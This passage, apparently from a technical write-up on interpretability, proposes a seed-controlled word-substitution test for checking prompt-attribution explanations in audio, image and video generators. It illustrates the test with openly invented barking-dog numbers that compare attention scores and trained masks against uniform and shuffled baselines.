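Both benchmarks rely on the scores a model gives to its output tokens, so they could be adapted to AudioGen but not directly to diffusion models. Searches of arXiv found no comparable benchmark for image generators. For audio, Kang and colleagues introduced their keep-and-remove measures along with AudioGenX. For video, the ratings that Jun and colleagues collected for motion maps measure plausibility, because a language model judged the maps by how they looked.

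### A minimal test for pictures, sound and video

A small test can combine the best parts of these approaches. It works on any generator that accepts a prompt and a seed.

1. Before generating anything, choose a property of the output and a question about it, such as "Can you hear barking?"
2. Generate outputs from the original prompt with many seeds, and compute the explanation for each.
3. Replace one word at a time so that the prompt stays natural, and generate again with the same seeds.
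4. Make two control sets, one with a harmless edit and one with the original prompt and new seeds.
5. Have the question answered by a judge that played no part in building the explanation and can't see which prompt was used.
6. Compare the word scores with the measured effects, and do the same for uniform scores and randomly shuffled ones.

The question could be whether the dog's mouth is open in a picture, or whether it opens and closes in a video. The following example uses sound. All its numbers are invented, and each row has 100 clips.

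| Prompt | Clips with barking | Fall | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog barks while rain falls | 90 | – | – |
| an animal barks while rain falls | 80 | 10 | 0.20 |
| a dog sits while rain falls | 55 | 35 | 0.70 |
| a dog barks while snow falls | 85 | 5 | 0.10 |
| a dog barks while rain pours | 90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Control: a dog barks as rain falls | 89 | 1 | – |
| Control: original prompt, new seeds | 88 | 2 | – |

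If we treat the clips as independent, the standard error is about 6 points for the 35-point fall for "barks" and about 5 for the 5-point fall for "rain". "Barks" clearly matters, the 10-point fall for "dog" is borderline, and the fall for "rain" could easily be chance.

Suppose two methods have scored the same four words. One takes its scores from attention weights, and the other trains masks as AudioGenX does. Each method's scores are averaged over the original 100 clips and scaled to add up to 1.

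| Word | Measured share | Attention | Masks | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| barks | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| rain | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| falls | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Average error | – | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Average error after random shuffling | – | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The attention scores look sensible, since dogs bark, but they do no better than equal or shuffled scores. The masks do much better than both. However, four words can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random order would match the best one about 4% of the time, and a real study would need many prompts.

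The calculation fails if no single replacement has an effect, as with the prompt about the CEO, and one then has to replace words in pairs. The test also measures average effects over seeds, so it can't show whether a claim about one clip is correct.

Testing a map over space or time takes one more step, which requires access to the model's attention. Suppose a map says that "barks" acts during one particular second of a five-second clip. One can block attention to the word in that second only, block it in a randomly chosen second, or reduce it by a fifth throughout the clip as a uniform baseline. If the bark disappears from 60 of 100 clips when the mapped second is blocked, but from only 20 with the random second and 10 with the uniform reduction (again invented numbers), the map has located a real effect. For a picture, the same test blocks a set of positions instead of a second, and for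 a video, a set of positions over several latent frames.

The word test in this example takes 700 clips for one prompt, which is manageable for short sounds and small pictures but requires a lot of compute for video. Using 25 seeds instead of 100 doubles the standard errors, so only drops of roughly 20 points or more would be distinguishable from noise.
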